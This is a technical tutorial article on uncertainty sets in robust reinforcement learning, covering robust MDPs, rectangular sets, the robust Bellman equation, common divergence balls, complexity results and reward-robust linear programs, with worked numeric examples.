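# Uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning: transitions, rewards, physical parameters and the target environment

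## What is an uncertainty set, and what does a robust policy optimise?

In reinforcement learning, a program uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Developers usually train the policy in a simulator or on a model estimated from past data, but the real environment differs from both. For example, the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the past data may cover too short a period to include a rare failure. Robust reinforcement learning deals with this mismatch by considering many possible environments and judging a policy by its worst result in any of them. This collection of environments is called the uncertainty set, or sometimes the "ambiguity set".

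In most of the theory, the members of the set differ only in their transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one situation to another, but the definition allows them to differ in much more.

### The ordinary problem

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from these parts:

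- a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions;
- a transition kernel P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move;
- a distribution p₀ over starting states;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π maps what has happened so far to a probability for each action. If it looks only at the current state, it is stationary. The expected return of a policy is the average discounted sum of its rewards:

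$$R(\pi, r, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the policy collects at successive steps, and E stands for the average over random outcomes.

The ordinary objective is to choose π to maximise R(π, r, P), with r and P known. Some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for every starting state.

A second way of writing the return will matter later. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

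$$\mu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

With γ = 0.9, for example, the entries of μ add up to 10 and show how the policy distributes those 10 units of discounted time across state-action pairs. The return is the sum, over all pairs, of μ(s, a) times the expected one-step reward at (s, a). Changing the reward affects the return but not μ, while changing the kernel also affects μ because the policy then spends its time in different states.

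### From one model to a set of models

Suppose that all anyone has is a finite record of past transitions. The obvious move is to average them into an estimate P̂ and solve the MDP for P̂. Grand-Clément's objection is that the value of a policy depends on the kernel in a complicated way (the formula inverts a matrix that contains the transition probabilities), so it is unclear whether a policy that does well under P̂ also does well under a kernel close by. The remedy is to keep P̂ as the nominal model, the best single estimate, and to put around it every kernel within some distance ρ:

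$$\mathcal{U} = \{P : |P(s,a,s') - \hat P(s,a,s')| \le \rho \ \text{ for all } s, a, s'\}$$

The number ρ is the radius. It need not be the same everywhere: a transition with thousands of observations can have a smaller radius than one with three (how to set it from data is a matter for later). The robust objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(r,P)\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi, r, P)$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of π, its lowest expected return over all members of the set. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest robust value.

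Researchers often describe the formula as a game. The designer commits to a policy, then an adversary, also called "Nature", sees the policy and picks the member of U under which it performs worst. The adversary is a mathematical device, and researchers don't assume that a real floor becomes more slippery in response to the robot's policy.

In the basic version, the adversary chooses one member of the uncertainty set at the start, and the policy can then react to what it observes. A small example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much reacting can help. From a start state, two actions lead either to a good state with reward 1 or to a bad state with reward 0, and then back to the start. The set contains two models. In one, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. The best stationary policy chooses between the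 actions with equal probability on every visit. A policy with memory can do this once, observe which state follows, and take the correct action from then on. With γ = 0.9, their worst-case returns are about 2.4 and 4.3, compared with 4.7 for a policy that takes the correct action from the start.

So a robust policy can learn which environment it is in, provided that the environment stays fixed. Whether it does is part of the problem definition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a tutorial survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), distinguishes static uncertainty, where the environment stays fixed, from dynamic uncertainty, where the adversary's earlier choices do not constrain its later ones.

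### What the set may contain

The max-min objective makes sense for any set of models, and the members can differ in any ingredient.

- **The kernel.** This is the default, as in the set U above.
- **The reward.** *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives transitions and reward distributions a radius each, so that a designer can trust one more than the other.
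- **The initial state.** *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), which concerns steering a linear system under noise of unknown distribution, allows for error in the distribution of the starting state as well as in the noise.
- **Physical parameters.** A robot's mass or the friction of a floor is a single number, but each value of it fixes the whole kernel, so one error moves many transition probabilities together.
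- **Whole environments.** The set can be a short list of complete MDPs that share their states and actions and have their own rewards and kernels.

Suilen and colleagues define an uncertainty set as a set of assignments of numbers to variables, subject to constraints. This definition allows errors to depend on each other. In one of their examples, a constraint makes one transition probability exactly twice another. Grand-Clément likewise allows joint constraints on rewards and transition kernels, so a low reward may be possible only with certain dynamics. Whether the set permits such dependencies or lets the adversary choose separately for each state (a rectangular set) greatly affects computation.

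Some work also includes uncertainty from outside the MDP's components. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) covers errors in the state the agent observes and the action it carries out, for instance from a faulty sensor or motor.

### A ramp and a corridor

A robot must cross a building by one of two routes. On the ramp, it succeeds with probability 0.9, and the reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure. The corridor always gives a reward of 7. Under this nominal model, the ramp has an expected reward of 9, so an ordinary policy takes it.

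Now let the true success probability lie anywhere between 0.9 − ρ and 0.9. The adversary picks the lower end, so the ramp's worst-case expected return is 10(0.9 − ρ). When ρ exceeds 0.2, this falls below 7 and the robust choice becomes the corridor. Choosing between the two routes at random does not help, because any probability of taking the ramp lowers the worst-case expected return. If the nominal model was right, switching to the corridor lowers the expected return by 9 − 7 = 2.

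| Radius ρ | Ramp, worst case | Corridor | Robust choice | Loss if the nominal model is right | Gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | ramp | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 7 | ramp | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 7 | either | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 7 | corridor | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | corridor | 2 | 3 |

Conservatism is the return that a robust policy gives up in the environment it actually meets in order to raise its worst case. The loss column shows this amount, which depends on the environment. For a robot in the corridor, if the ramp's true success probability is q, the loss is 10q − 7, which is 2 at q = 0.9, 1 at q = 0.8 and 0 at q = 0.7. Below q = 0.7, the cautious choice has the higher return.

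In the two right-hand columns, the gain in the worst case grows smoothly from zero, while the loss under the nominal model jumps straight to 2. At ρ = 0.21, the robust policy loses 2 under the nominal model to improve the worst case by 0.1, a tradeoff few people would accept. The max-min objective does not account for this loss because it treats the nominal model like any other member of the set.

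Uncertainty about the reward could produce the same switch. If the success probability stays at 0.9 and the prize falls from 10 to 10 − c, the corridor becomes the better choice once c exceeds about 2.2. The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart when there is only one decision. They can be distinguished over a sequence of decisions, because only an error in the transition kernel changes which states come next.

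### Measuring what caution costs

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), objected that worst-case analysis can yield a policy that is mediocre under every possible parameter. They proposed treating nominal and worst-case performance as separate goals and computing the whole curve of best compromises between them. In their example, an operator can either replace a machine or keep running it at an uncertain cost. The policy that ignores the uncertainty has an expected cost of 16.79 under the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case, while the fully robust policy has 18.76 and 25.68. The robust policy therefore raises the nominal cost by about 12 per cent and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12 per cent. The policies in between raise the nominal cost less but also give less protection in the worst case.

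A robust policy can also perform almost as well as the nominal policy when the nominal model holds. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* reports the same two quantities as functions of the radius. The "nominal gap" is the extra control cost of the robust policy when the nominal model holds, and the "worst-case gap" is the extra control cost of the nominal policy when the worst member of the set holds. In ten random instances of a small system, with radii from 0 to 10, the worst-case gap grew large while the nominal gap stayed small. This is probably partly because, in this kind of control, changing the size of the noise alters how the controller estimates the state of the system, but not the rule that turns the estimate into an action. The robot can only choose between two routes, and the safe one forfeits 2.

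Some conservatism gains nothing in the worst case, and a tie-break can remove it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that environments are seldom hostile; for example, the wind does not depend on how a drone's controller steers. It proposes keeping only the policies with the best worst case and then choosing one that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other does at least as well in every member of the set and better in some. At ρ = 0.2, both of the robot's routes guarantee 7, but the ramp yields more than 7 at every success probability above 0.7, so the tie-break selects the ramp. At ρ = 0.3, the tie-break changes nothing, because only the corridor has the best worst case.

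### Chance, ignorance and averages

The 0.9 in the example describes chance within a model, while the radius ρ describes doubt about the model. Even if a designer knew that the success probability was exactly 0.9, the robot would still fail one time in ten. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy. Doubt about whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.7 is epistemic uncertainty. More and better data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, as *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, ten thousand trial runs would give a precise estimate of the ramp's success rate without making the robot fall less often.

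The robust objective averages over chance outcomes within each model, through the expectation inside R, and then takes the minimum over models. A robust policy therefore does not necessarily avoid gambles. At ρ = 0 it takes the ramp despite the risk of falling. Every number in the table would stay the same if the corridor's 7 were the average of widely varying outcomes with known odds.

The designer could instead average over the models. If the designer thinks every success probability between 0.9 − ρ and 0.9 is equally likely, the ramp is worth 10(0.9 − ρ/2) on average. This stays above the corridor's 7 until ρ reaches 0.4, twice the radius at which the robust policy switches to the corridor. At ρ = 0.3, the ramp is worth 7.5 on average but only 6 in the worst case, so the two objectives lead to different choices. Neither choice is a mistake. Averaging lets a gain in one environment offset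 a loss in another, which is reasonable for a fleet of robots in many buildings but less so for one robot in one building where the ramp happens to be bad.

Optimising the average also requires a probability for each model, which optimising the worst case does not. Bertsimas (2011) distinguishes stochastic from robust optimisation on this basis, since the stochastic approach begins by assuming that the uncertainty has a probabilistic description. The distinction is older than either field. According to a biography from the University of St Andrews, the statistician Abraham Wald introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk in his first paper on decision theory. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats it separately from minimising an average risk. Intermediate objectives include the average over only the worst fraction of models (CVaR) and the shortfall from the best return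 possible in each model (regret). They are most useful when the set is a list of environments in which the policy may actually have to work.

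## Why is the uncertainty set usually placed on transition probabilities?

Several arguments support letting only the transition kernel vary: the field began with kernels estimated from data, kernel errors spread from state to state, independent reward errors leave an easy problem, and some reward errors can be rewritten as kernel errors. None of these is decisive. Kernels became the standard choice because, for kernel sets of a certain shape, a small change to the classic method for solving MDPs finds the best robust policy.

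### The field began with estimated kernels

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, in which an adversary already chose the transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. Givan, Leach and Dean gave each transition probability its own interval in the late 1990s, and Bagnell and colleagues studied uncertain transition kernels again in 2001. Most later work follows two papers from 2005, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and one by Iyengar.

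*A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) summarises both papers. Nilim and El Ghaoui built sets of plausible kernels from the likelihood of the observed transitions, prior information and an entropy-based distance. They showed that solving the robust problem takes about as much computation as solving the ordinary one. Iyengar put these sets into a single framework and reached a similar conclusion about computation. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) used a record of past states and actions to build a set that contains the true kernel with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The robust value is then a lower bound on the true return, with at least the same confidence.

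The reward stayed fixed in this framework. That makes sense when the reward defines what the designer wants the system to achieve, since there is then nothing to estimate, but less sense when someone has to measure or learn it. In Xu and Mannor's machine-replacement example, the uncertain quantity was a running cost. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, point to reward models trained on partly labelled data or on human preferences. Such a reward is an estimate, just as a transition kernel is, so the historical argument applies only when designers know their reward exactly.

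### Kernel errors spread to later states

Unlike a reward error, an error in the transition probabilities also changes how often the policy visits every later state. Gadot and colleagues call this a butterfly effect and believe researchers have focused on transition uncertainty because this effect makes it the harder problem.

For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and under the nominal model it never breaks. The model could be wrong in one of two ways. Either the machine really earns 0.99 per step, or it breaks down for good with probability 0.01 after each step and earns nothing from then on. With the breakdowns, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99γ).

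| Discount factor γ | Return under the nominal model | Loss from the reward error | Loss from the kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 49.7 |

In general, if every reward is off by at most c, the return is off by at most c/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model puts probability δ on the wrong next state at each step, the loss can reach 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), as it does for the machine. When δ is much smaller than 1 − γ, this is close to γδ/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps that matter, and the other from how much worse the wrong next state can be.

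This argument is therefore good only when future rewards carry a lot of weight. At γ = 0.5, the two errors in the table have the same effect. Reward errors can also be larger than 0.01. In route planning on a known map, the transitions are deterministic and all the uncertainty may be in the travel costs. Gadot and colleagues give this as one of the cases for studying reward uncertainty alone.

### Independent reward bounds give an ordinary MDP

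Suppose each reward r(s, a) can lie anywhere within c(s, a) of its nominal value r̂(s, a), independently of the other rewards. The return weights each reward by the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is never negative, so the worst case for any policy is that every reward takes its lowest value. The robust problem therefore becomes an ordinary MDP with reward r̂ − c, which any standard solver can handle.

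If the margin of error c is the same for every reward, the worst case lowers every policy's value by exactly c/(1 − γ). This does not change the ranking of policies, so the nominal policy is also the robust one and the margin adds no protection.

Kernels do not simplify in this way, even when the adversary chooses independently for each pair. The worst distribution over next states depends on which next states are bad, which in turn depends on what the policy does there. For the rectangular sets defined below, Grand-Clément proves that the robust policy is also optimal in an ordinary MDP with a particular worst-case kernel. But finding that kernel requires solving the robust problem, whereas r̂ − c is known before any computation starts.

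The same contrast appears in UCRL2, an exploration algorithm that Russel covers, which acts as if the best plausible environment, rather than the worst, were the real one. It uses the highest plausible reward for each state-action pair, but has to solve a new maximisation problem for each pair's transition probabilities in every round.

This is a good reason to leave rewards out only when reward errors are independent across state-action pairs. If the adversary instead has a fixed total error to distribute over all the pairs, the most damaging reward depends on how often the policy visits each pair, and the problem is no longer trivial.

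### Rewriting reward errors as transition errors

Kernel sets arguably also cover uncertain rewards, since adding states can turn reward uncertainty into transition uncertainty. For example, if a robot receives an unknown reward between 6 and 10 for delivering a parcel, we can replace the state after delivery with two copies that are identical from then on. Arriving in one copy gives a reward of 10 and arriving in the other gives 6, so the rewards are fixed and only the probability q of reaching the first copy is uncertain. The expected reward is 6 + 4q, so letting q range from 0 to 1 covers every reward from 6 to 10. A nominal reward of 9 corresponds to q = 0.75.

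The same construction works for any reward with known upper and lower bounds, and it at most doubles the number of states. It preserves the expected return, which depends only on the expected reward at each step, but it changes the spread of outcomes by replacing a certain but unknown payment with a lottery between 6 and 10. This matters for any objective that depends on more than the average outcome.

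It also changes what the policy can observe. The robot can see which copy it has reached, and over many deliveries it can estimate q. In the usual definition of a robust MDP, a policy can depend on past states and actions but not on the rewards received. Grand-Clément shows that seeing the rewards does not help if the reward set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Seeing the rewards can help a lot if the set is a short list of separate scenarios.

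Rewriting reward uncertainty as kernel uncertainty causes the biggest problem when reward errors depend on each other. The resulting kernel set has errors that depend on each other across states, and problems with such sets are hard in general. The original problem is much easier because the return is linear in the reward. Rewriting therefore works best for independent reward bounds, which were already easy to handle, and it hides the useful structure of other reward sets. The reverse rewriting isn't possible in general, because changing the rewards cannot reproduce a kernel error's effect on which states the policy visits.

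### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

The strongest reason for the standard choice is computational. A kernel set is sa-rectangular if the adversary picks the next-state distribution for each state-action pair from that pair's own set, with no constraint between pairs:

$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{sa}$$

It is s-rectangular if the adversary picks the distributions for all actions at a state together, but still independently of other states:

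$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{U}_{s}$$

Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. A set is s-rectangular if combining the probabilities at some states from one of its kernels with those at the remaining states from another always produces a kernel in the set. A set of kernels generated by one unknown friction coefficient is not s-rectangular, because the combined kernel can mix probabilities from two different coefficients, which no single coefficient would produce. Treating such a set as rectangular makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

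In an ordinary MDP, the value v(s) of a state is the best expected return from that state on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation: the value today is the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust version adds a minimum:

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

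For an s-rectangular set, the policy chooses a probability π(s, a) for each action before the adversary responds:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s,\cdot)}\ \min_{P_s\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_s}\ \sum_{a} \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

Robust value iteration solves either equation. It starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side at every state, uses the results as the new guess and repeats. It converges because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most ε at every state, then each expression in square brackets differs by at most γε. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference because the probabilities add up to 1, and neither can taking a minimum or a maximum. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error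 to less than 1 per cent of its initial size.

The contraction argument does not depend on rectangularity. Grand-Clément points out that the iteration converges for any closed and bounded kernel set, but only rectangularity guarantees that the limit is the robust value. Because the iteration minimizes at each state separately, ignoring links between states, it solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set. Gadot and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards. On a coupled reward set, the iteration finds the value for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. This value is a safe lower bound on the robust value, but it can be far too low.

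Some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. An s-rectangular set may instead give the adversary a limited budget to divide among the actions at a state, and the policy can then do better by randomising. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2, the only optimal stationary policy takes the first action with an irrational probability, √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

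If an s-rectangular set is convex, some stationary policy is always optimal. If it is neither convex nor sa-rectangular, a policy with memory may do better. In the earlier example, a policy with memory earned 4.3 and the best stationary policy earned 2.4 because the s-rectangular set contained just two models and so was not convex. If the designer adds all the mixtures of the two, the adversary can choose the one in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. A policy with memory then gains nothing from observing the outcomes, and the best worst-case return falls to 2.4.

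### One robust backup

Evaluating the right-hand side of the equation at one state is called a backup. Suppose a robot at a junction can drive on, earning a reward of 1. It then reaches a clear corridor worth 10 with probability 0.7, a slow one worth 6 with probability 0.2 or a blocked one worth 0 with probability 0.1. These worths are the current guesses for v, and γ = 0.9. The ordinary backup for driving on is

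$$1 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 0) = 8.38$$

Now let the adversary move up to 0.1 of the probability from any next state to any other. It does the most damage by taking it from the best state and giving it to the worst, which changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

$$1 + 0.9\,(0.6 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 0) = 7.48$$

If the robot's other action is to wait, with a guaranteed backup of 8, the robot drives on under the ordinary method and v(s) becomes 8.38. Under the robust method, it waits and v(s) becomes 8. The robust method's only extra work is finding the best and worst next states.

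### The common kernel sets

The set in this example is a total variation ball. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) formally define most of the commonly used sets in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. In each definition, p̂ is the nominal distribution for one state-action pair and p is a distribution the adversary may choose.

- **Total variation.** Half the sum of |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| is at most the radius, so the radius is the amount of probability that the adversary may move.
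- **L1.** The sum of |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| is at most the radius. This is the total variation set with the radius doubled.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL).** The sum of p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) is at most the radius, and p gives no probability to a state that p̂ rules out.
- **Wasserstein.** The cost of turning p̂ into p is at most the radius, where moving probability costs more the further apart the two states are.
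- **Contamination.** With probability 1 − R the next state follows p̂, and with probability R the adversary picks it freely.

To make the differences easier to see, suppose there is also a stairwell worth −20, to which the nominal model gives zero probability. For the Wasserstein set, the clear corridor, slow corridor, blocked corridor and stairwell lie in a row, each one unit from the next. The table gives the backup for driving on. The radii measure different things, so the rows don't rank the sets.

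| Set | Radius | Backup without the stairwell | Backup with the stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 7.48 | 5.68 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 7.48 | 5.68 |
| KL | 0.02 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 7.84 | 6.58 |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 7.64 | 5.84 |

The KL adversary cannot move any probability to the stairwell, which the nominal model treats as unreachable. That is an advantage if the stairwell really is unreachable, and a serious gap if it is merely missing from the data. With a large enough radius, a KL adversary can still reduce the probability of a possible transition to zero. This is why Lu and colleagues, who study long-run average reward, have to limit the radius of their KL sets to guarantee that the robust average reward is the same from every starting state. They need no such limit for total variation or Wasserstein sets. The Wasserstein adversary can move probability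 to the stairwell, but this uses little of its radius only when the probability comes from the blocked corridor next to it.

The contamination set has the simplest backup, which is (1 − R) times the nominal average plus R times the value of the worst state. Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), use this to learn a robust policy from a single stream of experience. Their method uses the value of each observed next state in place of the nominal average, so it doesn't need to store an estimate of the kernel. They prove that the number of samples it needs is within a constant factor of the number needed by ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each state-action pair.

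Wang and Zou also show that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball with the same radius. The total variation set must therefore be the more conservative of the two, because a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, as the table's values of 7.48 and 7.64 illustrate. Wang and Zou conclude the opposite.

### Why general kernel sets are hard

For a fixed stationary policy π, let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under π, and let r_π be the vector of expected one-step rewards. The values of the states are then

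$$v = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$$

This formula is linear in the rewards but nonlinear in the kernel, which appears inside a matrix inverse. With γ = 0.99, the machine from earlier has a return of 100 if it never breaks and about 33.6 if it breaks with probability 0.02 per step. These returns average about 66.8, but a machine with the average breakdown probability, 0.01, has a return of only about 50.3.

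Grand-Clément gives a good reason not to blame the difficulty on this nonlinearity. The return depends on the policy in much the same nonlinear way as on the kernel, yet finding the best policy in an ordinary MDP is easy because a policy can choose its action at each state independently of the others. An s-rectangular set likewise lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities at each state independently. For a fixed policy, the adversary then faces an MDP of its own, in which its "actions" at state s are the members of 𝒰_s, and standard methods solve it.

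Without that freedom, the problem can be very hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that no polynomial-time algorithm solves robust MDPs with general kernel sets unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even evaluating one policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

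Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town is a state with no actions to choose, and the reward is 1 whenever the traveller is in the home town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road so as to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. It cannot choose these probabilities separately for each town, because the probabilities of the roads leading into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads leading out.

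Under that constraint, the average time between visits home cannot exceed the number of towns, n. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can reach this bound only if the traveller comes home after exactly n steps every time, which requires the round trip to exist. With five towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.44 if the trip exists and higher otherwise. A fast way to compute worst-case returns would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly, which no one knows how to do.

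### How much of this needs rectangularity?

Results from 2026 show that, in one precise sense, no class of uncertainty sets broader than the rectangular sets keeps the Bellman equation. NP-hardness did not settle this question because it applies to general sets.

An example from Grand-Clément shows the problem. One unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects two states, and only the next reward counts (γ = 0). At state A, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. At state B, the policy can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1. If each state is considered separately, the worst case is p = 1 at A and p = 0 at B. The robust Bellman equation therefore gives both states a value of 0 and leads to the safe action at B.

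But p cannot be 1 and 0 at once. Suppose the process starts in A or B with equal probability, and the policy takes the gamble at B half the time. Its expected return is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

whatever p is. The gamble pays well in exactly the cases where A pays badly. The Bellman equation misses this hedge and reports 0 where the policy can guarantee 0.25. The best choice at B also depends on where the process starts: if it always starts at B, the safe action is best.

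The theorems in Grand-Clément's notes show that every coupled convex set has this problem for some reward. For a closed, bounded and convex kernel set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. With at least two states and two actions, s-rectangularity is also necessary and sufficient for every combination of reward function and discount factor to have a single policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. If that policy must also be deterministic, the set has to be sa-rectangular.

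These results are limited because they require good behaviour under every possible reward. A designer usually has one reward in mind, and a coupled set may cause no trouble for that reward. The proofs also rely on rewards that depend on the next state. Grand-Clément notes that several coupled models keep some of their good properties when rewards depend only on the current state and action. So the theorems explain why a general-purpose method needs rectangular sets, but they don't show that every coupled set is intractable.

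### Exact solutions and the shape of the ball

Problems with rectangular uncertainty sets vary in difficulty. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) studies when a strongly polynomial algorithm can find the exact robust value for sa-rectangular sets with a fixed discount factor. In such an algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the number of states and actions and does not depend on how many digits the inputs have.

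Their method is policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy against its worst-case kernel and improving it. For n states and m actions, the number of rounds grows no faster than nm for any closed and bounded uncertainty sets, but the computation needed for each evaluation depends on the shape of the set.

- For L∞ sets, which limit the change in each probability separately, evaluation takes on the order of n³ log² n steps of a second policy iteration, this time over the adversary's choices. The best earlier bound was n⁴ log² n.
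- For L1 sets, the same n³ log² n bound holds, and it gives the first strongly polynomial algorithm.
- For Lp sets with p = 2, 3 and so on, deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number.

For p = 2, that last problem has been open since 1976. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, or even shown that it belongs to NP. The roots come from the worst-case values. In the junction example, with an L2 ball of radius 0.1, the worst average value of the three corridors is 8.2 − 0.1 × √(152/3), or about 7.49. Such roots accumulate over many states, and comparing their sum with a threshold may require very many digits.

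This obstacle applies to computing the exact value. Robust value iteration can still approximate the value for an L2 set to any desired accuracy, so the obstacle is not a reason for practitioners to avoid such sets.

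## What changes when the reward is uncertain and the dynamics are known?

The robust problem becomes much easier when the transition kernel is known, even if reward errors at different states depend on each other. This is because the adversary can change the reward at each state but not how often a given policy visits it.

### The return as an inner product

Let r(s, a) be the expected one-step reward of a state-action pair. The return is then the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward:

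$$R(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle \mu_\pi, r \rangle$$

With the kernel fixed, μ depends only on the policy, so the return is linear in the reward. Doubling a reward error doubles its effect, and the effects of errors at two pairs add up. Finding the worst case for a given policy means minimising a weighted sum with known weights. Grand-Clément points out that efficient methods exist whenever the reward set is a polyhedron, meaning a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. These inequalities can link any number of states. For general kernel sets, by contrast, evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard.

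The possible occupancy measures also have a simple description. They are the non-negative solutions of the flow constraints, one for each state s′:

$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)$$

The left side is the discounted time spent in s′. The right side adds the contributions from starting in s′ and from arriving there from another state-action pair. Every policy, including those with memory, has a μ that satisfies these constraints. Conversely, every solution μ belongs to a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, b) over all actions b.

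Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point in a fixed polytope, which this section calls Q. If the kernel were uncertain, Q would not be fixed, because the adversary could change P, which appears in the flow constraints.

### Memory, order of play and a linear program

For any policy with memory, the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure earns the same return under every reward in the set, so it has the same worst case. Grand-Clément uses this argument to prove that a stationary policy is optimal for any compact (closed and bounded) reward set, even if the set is not convex or rectangular. When the transition kernel was uncertain instead, memory raised the guarantee from 2.4 to 4.3 in the example with two models.

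If the reward set is also convex, the order of play makes no difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ R(\pi, r) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \max_{\pi}\ R(\pi, r)$$

This follows from a classical minimax theorem, since the return is linear in μ when r is fixed and linear in r when μ is fixed. The set then contains a reward r* under which no policy can achieve a return above the robust value. But solving the ordinary MDP for r* may not give a robust policy, because several policies can be optimal for r* and some of them may do badly under other rewards.

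For a finite list of reward scenarios r₁, …, r_K, the robust problem is a linear program. Its variables are the occupancy measure and a single number t, the guaranteed return:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu,\,t}\quad & t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K, \\
& \sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \\
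& \mu(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s, a.
\end{aligned}$$

Each extra scenario adds one constraint to the program. In the earlier example with states A and B, an unknown number p between 0 and 1 made the expected reward 1 − p at A and 2p − 1 for the gamble at B. Only the next reward counted, so we can treat p as an unknown in the reward function. The return is linear in p, so the worst case is always p = 0 or p = 1, and two scenarios are enough. If the process starts in A or B with equal probability and the policy gambles at B with probability y, the two constraints are t ≤ (1 − y)/2 and t ≤ y/2. The best choice is y = 1/2, the hedge that the robust Bellman equation does not produce.

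The same approach works for a polytope of rewards, although the polytope can have too many corners to list. If 50 rewards each have their own upper and lower bound, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners. Linear programming duality avoids listing them by replacing the adversary's minimisation with an equivalent maximisation. Combining this with the designer's maximisation again gives a linear program of moderate size. For sets with curved boundaries, a similar step usually gives a convex program, which also has good solvers.

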